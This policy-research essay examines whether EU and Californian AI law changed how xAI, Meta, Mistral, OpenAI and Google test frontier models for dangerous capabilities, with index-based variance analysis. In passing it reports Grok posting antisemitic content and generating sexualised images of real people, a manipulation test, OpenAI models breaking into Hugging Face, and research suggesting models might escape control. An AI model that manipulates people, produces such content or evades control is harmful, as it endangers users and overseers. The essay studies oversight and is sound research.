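The Grok 4.20 card's section on "harmful manipulation", one of the Code's four mandatory risks, contains a single test, in which Grok tries to trick another AI model into saying a codeword. xAI had already reported the same test in Grok 4's card in August 2025, under the heading "persuasion". The Code may have led xAI to change the heading, but there is no sign that it led xAI to run a new test.

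California's SB 53 could also explain some of these changes. xAI (2025) issued a new version of its framework on 31 December 2025, the day before that law took effect, and stated that it complied with the law. The Code's influence is much clearer in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before European enforcement began. xAI (2026) names the Code's safety chapter as the source of its four main risks and some of its terms. The company commits to writing risk scenarios, estimating the probability and severity of harm, adding a safety margin and releasing a model only if its risks are acceptable, which is the sequence the Code prescribes. But the section on accepting risks gives no numbers, whereas the August 2025 framework had two, so outsiders can no longer check a model's score against a published limit, as critics did with the coding model.

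xAI published its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) two weeks later. The card has no section on manipulation or loss of control, although the new framework lists both as main risks. xAI says the card is mainly meant to show what the model can do and where it is most useful. It reports a score of 80.4% on the hacking test CyberGym, compared with 73.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also presents the model's ability to automate parts of AI research as an advantage, although people who study loss of control worry about faster automated research.

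xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) appeared ten days after enforcement began, with two more sets of cyber tests and two more on biology. This could be an effect of enforcement, but it also fits a company whose models were getting better at hacking and biology and which wanted to show it. The public cards can't show whether xAI dropped its tests for manipulation or sent the results only to the AI Office, as the Code permits.

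Several other events could explain why xAI began to publish in August 2025:

- In the week of Grok 4's launch, the chatbot posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's staff did not mention this in their hour-long demonstration, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).
- Researchers at rival companies criticised the missing card.
- On 14 July the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.
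- Microsoft wanted to sell the model through its cloud service. In its listing for Microsoft's *Grok 4*, it warns customers that its own evaluations found the model less aligned than others on offer, and refers them to xAI's card.

xAI came under more pressure in late 2025 and early 2026, when users of the social network X had Grok produce sexualised pictures of real people, including at least 23,000 images of children (Vergnolle (2026), *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). The Commission investigated under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. The scandal came between the model cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, so it may have contributed to the fuller testing in the second. In June 2026 a former engineer claimed that xAI had fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick (2026), *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after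 raising Grok safety concerns*). If he is right, employees who wanted more caution had little influence at the company.

In November 2026, xAI began adding invisible watermarks to text that Grok generates worldwide and said it was responding to the AI Act, according to IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026). The law can thus change what xAI does even outside Europe. On testing, xAI has linked its framework to European and Californian rules, but it hasn't said that either set of rules made it run a particular test.

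### Meta

Meta had published dangerous-capability results for Llama 3.1 before the Code existed. Its first framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control. In it, Meta committed to withholding a model that reached a "high" risk level and to stopping development of one that reached a "critical" level. Meta's silence about its Llama 4 tests began two months later, three months before it refused the Code.

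After refusing to sign the code, Meta published more of its testing, including the biological and chemical tests that the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index lists for its leading model. Meta would still need test results to show that it complied with Article 55 of the AI Act by other means, whereas a developer that had decided to ignore the Act would have had little legal reason to provide them. California's SB 53 would also require Meta to publish risk assessments for any model above that law's threshold.

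Meta's ties and abilities had also changed. In June 2025 it paid about $14 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, largely to recruit its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work. Three months earlier, Wang had published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who advises xAI. Scale AI had also worked with the center on several tests of honesty and dangerous knowledge. Meta's community ties may therefore have become stronger just before it turned down the Code, so it would be a mistake to treat the company as a refuser whose ties were always weak.

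Its models also improved. The first model in the Muse family arrived in April 2026, and Wang described Muse Spark 1.3, released on 2 September, as competitive with a recent version of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Better models carry more risk and attract more attention, which could explain more testing even if the law had no effect.

Since enforcement began, the main public question about Meta's legal position has been whether it will publish its models' weights. The Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) points out. Publishing the weights therefore only partly determines what Meta owes under the Act, although the later *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) treats that choice as decisive. Muse Wonder, which Meta released in October 2026, probably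 counts as a model with systemic risk if it is as capable as Meta says, in which case Meta must test it whether or not it publishes the weights. Meta published no benchmarks at launch to support its claim that the model matches ChatGPT and Claude, so outsiders had little basis for judging how dangerous it might be.

Meta can also limit its European exposure by keeping a model out of the EU, as it did before the Code existed. In July 2024 it said that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. The licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 deny the right to use their multimodal models to people living in the EU and companies based there, although Europeans may use products that other firms build on them. Privacy law was a large part of the dispute at the time, so Meta was not trying to avoid frontier risk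 testing. Still, the case shows that strict rules can lead a firm to withhold a product instead of complying.

US federal policy also put pressure on Meta. The company still had no CAISI testing agreement in May 2026, and the White House reportedly pressed it to take part in June. It is unclear whether Meta then signed one, but it signed the non-binding White House accord in September.

### Mistral

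The gap between signing and published testing is widest at Mistral. In Seoul, it and other companies pledged to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such frameworks in March 2025. Meta, Google and OpenAI each had one, and xAI had a draft, but Mistral had none. Missing the deadline carried no penalty.

In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's models were 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Enkrypt sells protection against such failures, and its test measured how readily the models answered, not how much their answers would help an attacker. Still, Mistral could have addressed this public criticism with a dangerous-capability evaluation.

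Mistral, which is based in the EU, signed the Code that summer and accepted its safety chapter in full. It released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, and the 2026 index still lists no published tests of Mistral's leading model for biological or chemical weapons risks. This looks like strong evidence against the hypothesis that legal exposure explains testing.

Mistral's lack of published tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because Article 55 may have required very little of the company during this period. Mistral has until August 2027 to make Large 2 comply, and Large 3 may well fall below the compute threshold. If so, Mistral had signed a chapter that did not yet require it to test either model. If Large 3 is above the threshold, Mistral had to send the AI Office a full report but could keep most of it confidential. The lack of published tests is consistent with either case, and also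 with Mistral ignoring its duties during a year without fines.

Weak ties, limited capability or commercial priorities would each explain Mistral's silence about its testing just as well. Its models are less capable than the leading American ones, and it sells largely to European companies and governments that want an alternative to American suppliers. Those customers may care more about where their data is stored than about a virology test. Some of the AI Office's first safety requests went to recipients in Europe, but officials did not name them, so it isn't known whether Mistral had to account for its testing.

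### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google already tested a great deal before they signed the code. In July 2025, before the European duties began, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with its strictest biological safeguards to date, because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice cause severe harm. It made that decision under its own Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023. Google DeepMind published a paper on dangerous-capability evaluations in early 2024 and a framework soon afterwards.

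It is more useful to ask whether either company began to test for a risk it had previously left out. The two companies moved in opposite directions on manipulation, which the Code requires developers to cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its framework in April 2025, and the system card for GPT-5, released five days after the European duties began, did not restore it to that list. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, about two months after the Commission published the Code, and covered it in the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro that November.

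The timing and wording of Google's change suggest that the Code influenced it. However, Google's researchers had already included persuasion and deception in their 2024 paper, and the company presented the new category as a continuation of its own work, so the Code may have brought forward a change that Google would have made anyway. OpenAI's case shows that a signatory could leave manipulation, one of the Code's four mandatory risks, out of its main public tests, although OpenAI may have assessed it privately for the AI Office.

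As enforcement approached, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency practices matched the Code. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported this account on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The timing suggests that the company wanted to show regulators that it complied. But matching existing practices to a legal text is different from changing them, and most of the testing OpenAI matched to the Code was older than the Code.

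Signatories also differed in how much they disclosed about safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares how four developers responded when they could no longer rule out that their best models had dangerous biological abilities. OpenAI and especially Anthropic described their safeguards reasonably well and gave decent evidence that they worked. Google DeepMind said almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI said only that it had deployed filters. All four had signed the safety chapter, so its text cannot explain the difference.

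Since August 2026 OpenAI has also halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns. European enforcement had just begun, but the company was still dealing with the consequences of its models breaking into Hugging Face. Either could have made it more cautious, as could the models' growing abilities.

### What the comparison supports

Of the twelve developers on METR's list in March 2025, six later signed the whole Code and xAI signed the safety chapter. Most of the big signatories had thus accepted the idea of a safety framework before they saw the final text, and signing was less of a burden for them than it would have been for a firm starting from nothing. Comparing them with firms that stayed out would make habits the signatories already had look like effects of the Code.

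Among the four developers, signing the code was not consistently linked to publishing more test results. Meta refused to sign and began publishing results again. Mistral signed and published none that the index could find. OpenAI signed and continued much as before. Only xAI signed and clearly expanded its published testing, and it did so in the same weeks as a public scandal, criticism from rivals and a large government contract. Meta is also the only major American developer that refused, so a single decision by the company could reverse the result.

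The histories show that the Code influenced what developers wrote. xAI took its list of risks from the Code's safety chapter, which it cites, and Google added manipulation to its framework soon after the Code required developers to cover it. Community ties alone do not easily explain these changes, especially at xAI, where ties were weak and the borrowed wording appeared a month before enforcement began.

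There is much less evidence that the Code led any developer to run a test it would not have run otherwise. xAI renamed its manipulation test but kept the old design, and its public model cards stopped covering manipulation once the new framework was in force. The AI Office should have more informative evidence, because signatories must send it their full evaluation results for models with systemic risk. Until it publishes some of that material, outsiders can tell from the public record that European law changed developers' frameworks, but not how much it changed their testing.

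## Ratings of developers compared across and within countries

Case histories follow a few firms closely but don't show how firms differ across the whole group. Ratings score many firms on one scale, so we can calculate how much of the variation in scores is between countries, whose laws differ, and how much is between firms with strong and weak community ties. With only nine firms, we can't generalize the result to others.

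### Two sets of ratings

The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index uses evidence up to 3 June. Future of Life Institute staff gathered material on 37 indicators in six domains, and a panel of seven experts gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged the grades within each domain, and averaged the six domain scores.

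The risk assessment domain comes closest to measuring frontier risk testing. Its six indicators cover dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, trials with human participants, independent review of a firm's evaluations, outside testing before release, and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws). This domain makes up only a sixth of the overall score. The other domains cover current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

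The table also gives the Future of Life Institute's scores from December 2025, when the index did not include Mistral.

| Firm | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D | D+ |
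| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D+ | F |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | F |

Two of the six testing indicators did not distinguish between the firms in 2026. The institute found no independent review of evaluations at any of the nine firms, and no trial with human participants for any of the models it graded. The differences in the last column therefore come from the other four indicators.

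The second set of ratings covers written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

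This study measures what firms promise, so a firm can score well and then fail to run the tests. It also leaves out firms that never published a framework, including Mistral and all the Chinese developers. The index is therefore better for comparing countries, while the framework study adds more American firms.

### Dividing up the variation

The nine firms' overall scores in July 2026 average 11.47 ÷ 9 = 1.274. The calculation starts with each score's distance from this average. Squaring these distances makes them all positive and gives more weight to large ones.

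| Firm | Country | Community ties | Score | Distance from average | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Strong | 2.66 | 1.386 | 1.92 |
| OpenAI | US | Strong | 2.28 | 1.006 | 1.01 |
| Google DeepMind | US | Strong | 2.01 | 0.736 | 0.54 |
| Meta | US | Weak | 1.32 | 0.046 | 0.00 |
| Z.ai | China | Weak | 0.88 | −0.394 | 0.16 |
| Alibaba | China | Weak | 0.87 | −0.404 | 0.16 |
| xAI | US | Weak | 0.65 | −0.624 | 0.39 |
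| DeepSeek | China | Weak | 0.47 | −0.804 | 0.65 |
| Mistral | France | Weak | 0.33 | −0.944 | 0.89 |
| Total | | | 11.47 | | 5.72 |

The classification of ties relies on founders and early staff. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several had worked on safety. OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised to develop AI safely, and Shane Legg had written about the dangers of machine superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so it counts as American here.

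To find the variation between groups, we replace each firm's score with its group's average. For each group, we then multiply the number of firms by the squared distance between that average and 1.274, and add the results.

| Group | Firms | Average score | Distance from 1.274 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 1.784 | 0.510 | 1.30 |
| China | 3 | 0.740 | −0.534 | 0.86 |
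| France | 1 | 0.330 | −0.944 | 0.89 |
| **All countries** | 9 | | | **3.05** |
| Strong ties | 3 | 2.317 | 1.042 | 3.26 |
| Weak ties | 6 | 0.753 | −0.521 | 1.63 |
| **Both levels of ties** | 9 | | | **4.89** |

Differences between countries therefore account for 53% of the variation (3.05 ÷ 5.72), and differences between strong and weak ties account for 85% (4.89 ÷ 5.72).

These shares add up to 138%, so they must overlap. The three firms with strong ties are all American, and their high scores raise both the American average and the strong-ties average. The calculation counts the same high scores once under country and again under ties.

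We can measure the overlap by using both classifications at once, which gives four groups: American firms with strong ties, other American firms, Chinese firms and Mistral. These groups account for 90% of the variation. Country adds only 5 percentage points to what ties alone account for, while ties add 37 points to what country alone accounts for. The remaining 48 points are shared by country and ties, and we can't use these scores to divide them. The last 10% is variation among firms in the same group.

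Random groupings of the nine firms would account for 25% of the variation on average with three groups and 12.5% with two, so both results are well above chance. But the firms with strong ties are exactly the three highest scorers, and no other division into two groups would give a share as large as 85%. Picking three firms at random would produce this division only one time in 84. That is striking if we classify the firms without regard to their scores, but someone who already knows the scores may be tempted to draw the line there.

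The same three firms also had the most capable models, so grouping the firms by capability instead of ties could produce the same groups and the same 85%. The calculation therefore gives no reason to prefer ties over capability as the explanation.

### American firms compared with one another

The five American firms' grades run from 0.65 to 2.66, most of the span of the whole index, and account for 96% of the variation within countries. All five firms face the same European and Californian rules for models above the legal thresholds. If the text of the law determined how much firms test, their grades should be closer together.

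All five published tests for biological, chemical and cyber dangers and for some form of deception. The Future of Life Institute's tables show larger differences elsewhere:

| Model graded | Tests of automated AI research | Separate tests of manipulation | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | AISI |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | Five, including AISI and CAISI |
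| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Three |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Yes | No | Eight |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 | No | No | None |

The ties hypothesis explains part of this pattern. Anthropic and Google tested for manipulation, which the European Code covers but SB 53 doesn't. But the institute found no manipulation tests in OpenAI's card, even though OpenAI signed the Code and has strong ties. Meta has weaker ties but named eight outside testers, while Anthropic named only one. A panel member criticised Anthropic's "minimal external footprint".

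Developers' use of trials with human participants is also hard to explain by law. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial of this kind since GPT-5 in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The most expensive kind of test therefore disappeared from OpenAI's published record as the law became stricter. The Code lists such trials only as an example of a suitable method, so a firm can drop them and still comply.

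The spread in ratings also predates these laws. On 13 July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025), a website that scores developers on safety, gave Anthropic 44% for risk assessment, OpenAI 32% and Google DeepMind 29%. Meta, xAI and Microsoft each got 1%, and DeepSeek got 0%. Neither the European duties nor SB 53 applied yet, so these laws could have created the gap only if firms were already preparing for them. Differences in capability explain the gap only partly, because xAI had released Grok 4, a model close to the frontier, four days earlier.

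The framework study shows a similar but smaller spread. Stelling and colleagues scored its nine American firms from 11% for the start-up Magic to 34% for Anthropic, with Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. By the same calculation, grouping all twelve firms by country accounts for 35% of the variation in scores, while grouping them instead into the three firms with strong ties and the rest accounts for 53%. The country figure means little because three of the four countries have only one firm each, and random scores would give 27% on average.

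Commitments to specific testing practices don't follow ties closely either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six American firms whose policies cover capability elicitation: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI, Magic and Nvidia are missing from the list. Size and resources would explain the pattern about as well as ties, except at xAI and Nvidia.

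The institute graded xAI on Grok 4.1, whose card predates SB 53, even though the fuller card for Grok 4.20 came out two months before the evidence cutoff. xAI's low testing grade is therefore weak evidence of what it did under Californian law, so it counts for less against the view that legal exposure explains testing.

The law also doesn't affect all American firms equally. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 so that officials could assess it. Both interventions came after the index's evidence cutoff, so they can't explain its scores. But they show that a more capable model can increase its developer's legal exposure, which will make the effects of law and capability harder to separate in future editions.

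### Low-scoring American firms and Chinese firms

The Independent reported that American companies led the December 2025 scores and Chinese ones came last. The averages support this, but only because of three high-scoring American firms. xAI scored 1.17 and Meta 1.10, close to the average of 1.04 for the three Chinese firms, one of which, Z.ai, scored slightly higher than Meta. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each got a D for testing, and Z.ai got a D+.

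These ratings are hard to explain under the law hypothesis. Meta and xAI had faced European duties for their new models since August 2025, yet they were rated no higher than the Chinese firms, which had no binding duty to test for severe risks. The ties hypothesis predicts this result because all five firms have weaker ties than the leaders. However, the law hypothesis could still be right if the European duties had little force, since the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

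By July 2026 the overall scores were still close, with xAI at 0.65 and the Chinese firms averaging 0.74, but these scores are a poor measure of testing because they also cover current harms. xAI got an F for current harms, where the panel criticised it for sexualised images made with Grok, while Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-. For risk assessment, xAI got a D-, Meta a D+, and all three Chinese firms an F.

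Between the two editions, the period in which SB 53 took effect, the average risk assessment grade of the five American firms fell from 2.06 to 1.78, while that of the Chinese firms fell from 1.10 to 0. The American firms' lead therefore grew by 0.82 points, as we would expect if SB 53 had made them publish more.

The comparison is fragile because only Meta's grade rose, and only by a third of a letter. The panel also changed, with two members leaving and one joining, and most of the grades in the second edition are for newer models. The Chinese firms may simply have had stricter graders. Meta's improvement also followed changes in its leadership and models in 2025 and 2026, either of which could explain it without SB 53.

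### How other choices change the estimate

The results depend on which firms we include, how we classify them and which scores we use. Each row below repeats the calculation with one change. The risk assessment rows use the published letter grades converted to numbers.

| Scores and firms used | Between countries | Between levels of ties |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scores, July 2026 | 53% | 85% |
| Without xAI | 80% | 84% |
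| Without Mistral | 43% | 87% |
| xAI counted as having strong ties | 53% | 49% |
| Risk assessment grades only, July 2026 | 76% | 84% |
| The same, with a D for the three Chinese firms and Mistral | 38% | 95% |
| The same, with a C+ for Meta and xAI | 100% | 40% |
| Overall scores, December 2025, eight firms | 39% | 94% |

Removing xAI raises the share of variation between countries from 53% to 80%, because the remaining American firms all score higher than every Chinese firm. Removing Mistral lowers it to 43%, because Mistral is the only French firm and its whole distance from the average counts as variation between countries. When each of the nine firms is dropped in turn, the share ranges from 43% to 80% for countries but only from 82% to 92% for ties.

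The share for ties changes far more when we reclassify a firm. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, also co-founded OpenAI and gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so one could reasonably count xAI as having strong ties based on founders alone. Doing so lowers the share for ties from 85% to 49%, slightly below the share for countries. Supporters of the ties hypothesis must therefore argue that ties matter only if people with safety convictions run a firm's testing, and that at xAI they don't. This is plausible because the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, but outsiders can't easily check who has influence inside a company.

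Using only the risk assessment grades raises the share for countries to 76%, mainly because all the Chinese firms and Mistral get an F. The share for ties barely changes, at 84%. The overlap grows to 62 percentage points, so the grades most relevant to testing separate the two explanations least well.

Firms earn higher grades by publishing their tests, so the estimate depends heavily on which firms keep their testing private. If the three Chinese firms and Mistral had run unpublished tests that deserved a D, the share of the variation accounted for by country would fall to 38% and the share accounted for by ties would rise to 95%. If instead Meta and xAI had secretly tested as thoroughly as the leaders, country would account for all the variation and ties for 40%. Both cases are hypothetical, but firms in both groups have reportedly run unpublished tests.

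The choice of criteria probably favours firms with strong ties to the safety community. The Future of Life Institute belongs to that community and says it wants to create reputational pressure on companies. Its indicators include whether a firm answered the institute's own survey and whether it supports outside safety research, which is a kind of community tie. Firms also get credit for signing the European Code, so the index partly measures their response to the law. These indicators can't be the main reason for the 85%, because the share for ties is about the same in the risk assessment domain, which includes none of them. But the testing indicators still reflect the community's views about which dangers matter and what good tests look like.

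Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI carried out the framework study. They disclose that SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind's. The score may reflect a bias towards their own approach, but it also shows that a firm can improve its written policy with help from the safety community.

Rating how models behave is one way to avoid the bias towards publication. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) tested models from the same nine firms with 1,188 items drawn from 19 public benchmarks on the Code's four mandatory risks. The items were reworded and placed in simulated working situations so that models could not rely on having seen them before. Anthropic scored highest, with 73.5 out of 100, followed by OpenAI (67.5), xAI (59.6), Z.ai (59.3) and Google (50.9).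 Mistral came last with 17.9.

On these scores, the share for ties drops to 37% and the share for countries is 49%. Much of the apparent effect of ties may therefore be on what firms disclose more than on how safely their models behave. But a model's good behaviour, like a pass on China's content tests, doesn't show that its developer has measured what the model could do without safeguards.

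## How existing practice and safety advocates shaped the laws

If the safety community helped to write the laws, part of the apparent effect of law on how much a developer tests is also an effect of community ties, which have so far appeared as a competing explanation. Lawmakers may also have copied into law the testing that developers were already doing. The drafting records of the European Code and of California's SB 53 contain evidence of both.

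### Company frameworks and the drafts of the Code

| Date | Company practice | European law |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Political agreement on the AI Act |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's framework; Seoul pledge | |
| November 2024 | | First draft of the Code |
| December 2024 | | Second draft |
| February 2025 | Frameworks from Meta and (in draft) xAI | |
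| March 2025 | METR counts twelve frameworks | Third draft |
| July 2025 | | Final Code |

The first three frameworks are thus at least six months older than the first draft of the Code, which also required a framework. But negotiators agreed on the Act, which has its own testing duty, nine days before OpenAI published its framework, when only Anthropic's existed. The tests are a little older than the frameworks, since OpenAI had described dangerous-capability evaluations of GPT-4 in March 2023.

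The drafters acknowledged some of this influence. Their first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, listed research on AI governance, international approaches and earlier EU codes among its sources. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added "industry best practice" a month later.

*Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025) looks for precedents for the measures in the code's third draft. Stelling, who led the study of safety frameworks, and other researchers took each measure under the draft's 16 safety commitments and searched companies' public documents, such as frameworks and model cards, for relevant passages. They covered more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and found relevant passages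 from at least five companies for most of the measures. A relevant passage may promise less than the draft required, and a company may not keep its promise, so the study measures how far the draft matched companies' documents better than how far it matched their conduct.

According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the framework the Code requires resembles companies' existing safety policies, while CSET considers that the final safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Both can be right, because each measure may have a precedent at some company even if the typical company follows only some of them. Stelling's study of safety frameworks points to a similar gap, since a company that combined the best existing practices would have scored far above the median.

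### Who wrote the safety chapter

Thirteen experts drafted the Code, and nine of them led the three working groups on safety and security. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, according to the third draft from the European Commission. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes their backgrounds.

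| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria who has worked on evaluations | Marta Ziosi of the AI Governance Initiative; Alexander Zacherl, an early member of AISI |
| Technical mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report | Daniel Privitera, who works on AI risk management in Germany; Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of AISI |
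| Governance | Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow in technology policy | Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a non-profit research centre; Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford |

Most of the nine had worked on severe risks from AI before they drafted the Code. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, is the clearest exception. Their backgrounds are good evidence that people from the safety community directly shaped the text. But the drafters had to work within Article 55, answer hundreds of written submissions on each draft, and produce a text that the Commission and the member states would approve.

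Both sides complained that the other had too much influence. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, objects that "members of civil society" led the working groups. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that companies had the advantage. The AI Office invited model providers to special workshops with the chairs, and 15 US companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow. That speed and technicality favour companies and specialist safety groups over organisations such as writers' associations.

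### What industry pressure changed

Industry's best-documented lobbying success came between the second and third drafts of the Code. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved from the mandatory list of risks to the optional one, and the drafters moved it. The third draft kept weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation on the mandatory list. The lobbying therefore left the Code closer to the safety community's priorities, although the companies probably did not want that result.

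Industry bodies also objected to outside testing, calling the external risk assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* (March 2025). But a representative of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that this resistance was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The testing provisions may have survived partly because companies put more effort elsewhere.

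Pressure continued during the last round, when the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, according to Euronews (2025). In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest text. They argued that officials had come to measure success by whether big companies signed, which let a company demand changes by threatening not to sign.

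The final text differed from the third draft in several ways:

- The safety chapter has 10 commitments, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, down from 16. Much of the drop came from merging, so it says little about strictness.
- The third draft's commitment on outside testing before release made an exception only for models that were "sufficiently safe". The final chapter also excuses a signatory that searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.
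- The third draft set a minimum level of protection against theft of a model's weights, taken from a scale by RAND. The final chapter lets each signatory define its own security goal, within limits.

The second and third changes gave developers more leeway. Members of the European Parliament objected to significant late changes, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, while industry groups still found the Code too restrictive. No public record connects either change to a particular company's request, whereas the lobbying papers do make that connection for discrimination. But the drafters made the copyright chapter stricter, even though companies had lobbied hardest there, by replacing promises of "best efforts" with firm commitments, according to the law firm Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice*.

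### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, was stricter. It would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. A firm's position on the bill was a poor guide to how much it tested. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement and later judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it, even though xAI published no dangerous-capability results at the time.

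Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models and lacked an empirical basis. He then set up a working group under Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, none of them mainly known for work on catastrophic risk. In June 2025 the group published a report recommending transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Rishi Bommasani, the report's first-named author, was also a vice-chair of the European working group on transparency, so the two laws shared at least one contributor.

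SB 53 began as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing. At that stage, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* recorded no timely opposition. Wiener added the transparency rules in July 2025, after the working group reported. The bill's co-sponsor Encode AI (2025) said the additions drew on its recommendations.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote two analyses of the bill, both titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The first, of 16 July, sets out amendments that made the bill stricter, and the second, of 11 September, lists the cuts that followed "to address opposition concerns".

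| | SB 1047 | SB 53 after the July amendments | SB 53 in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess the model before release | Describe testing procedures "in specific detail" | Describe the approach to setting and assessing risk thresholds |
| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Explain the decision | Describe how assessments enter into the decision |
| Independent audits | Required | Required from 2030 | None |
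| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |

For a model with $100 million of training compute, SB 1047's penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53. The legislature also dropped a July provision requiring developers to describe how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. Both cuts made it easier for developers to comply without better tests.

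The July analysis gives unusually direct evidence that company practice shaped the law. Committee staff quoted the working group's examples from Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, in which the companies compared test results with their own thresholds for danger. The staff noted that developers commonly used such thresholds, and the bill's author agreed to require them. He also agreed to limit the bill to firms with revenue above $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently mentioned in its proposal, though the legislature later raised it to $500 million. A draft finding stated that developers had "already voluntarily committed" to writing safety protocols and releasing results.

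Earlier tests were also part of the case for legislation. The committee cited OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, Anthropic's Claude 4 system card, and experiments by the safety non-profits Apollo Research and Palisade Research as evidence that models might escape control. A developer that tests its models and publishes the results can therefore increase its own later legal exposure and its rivals'.

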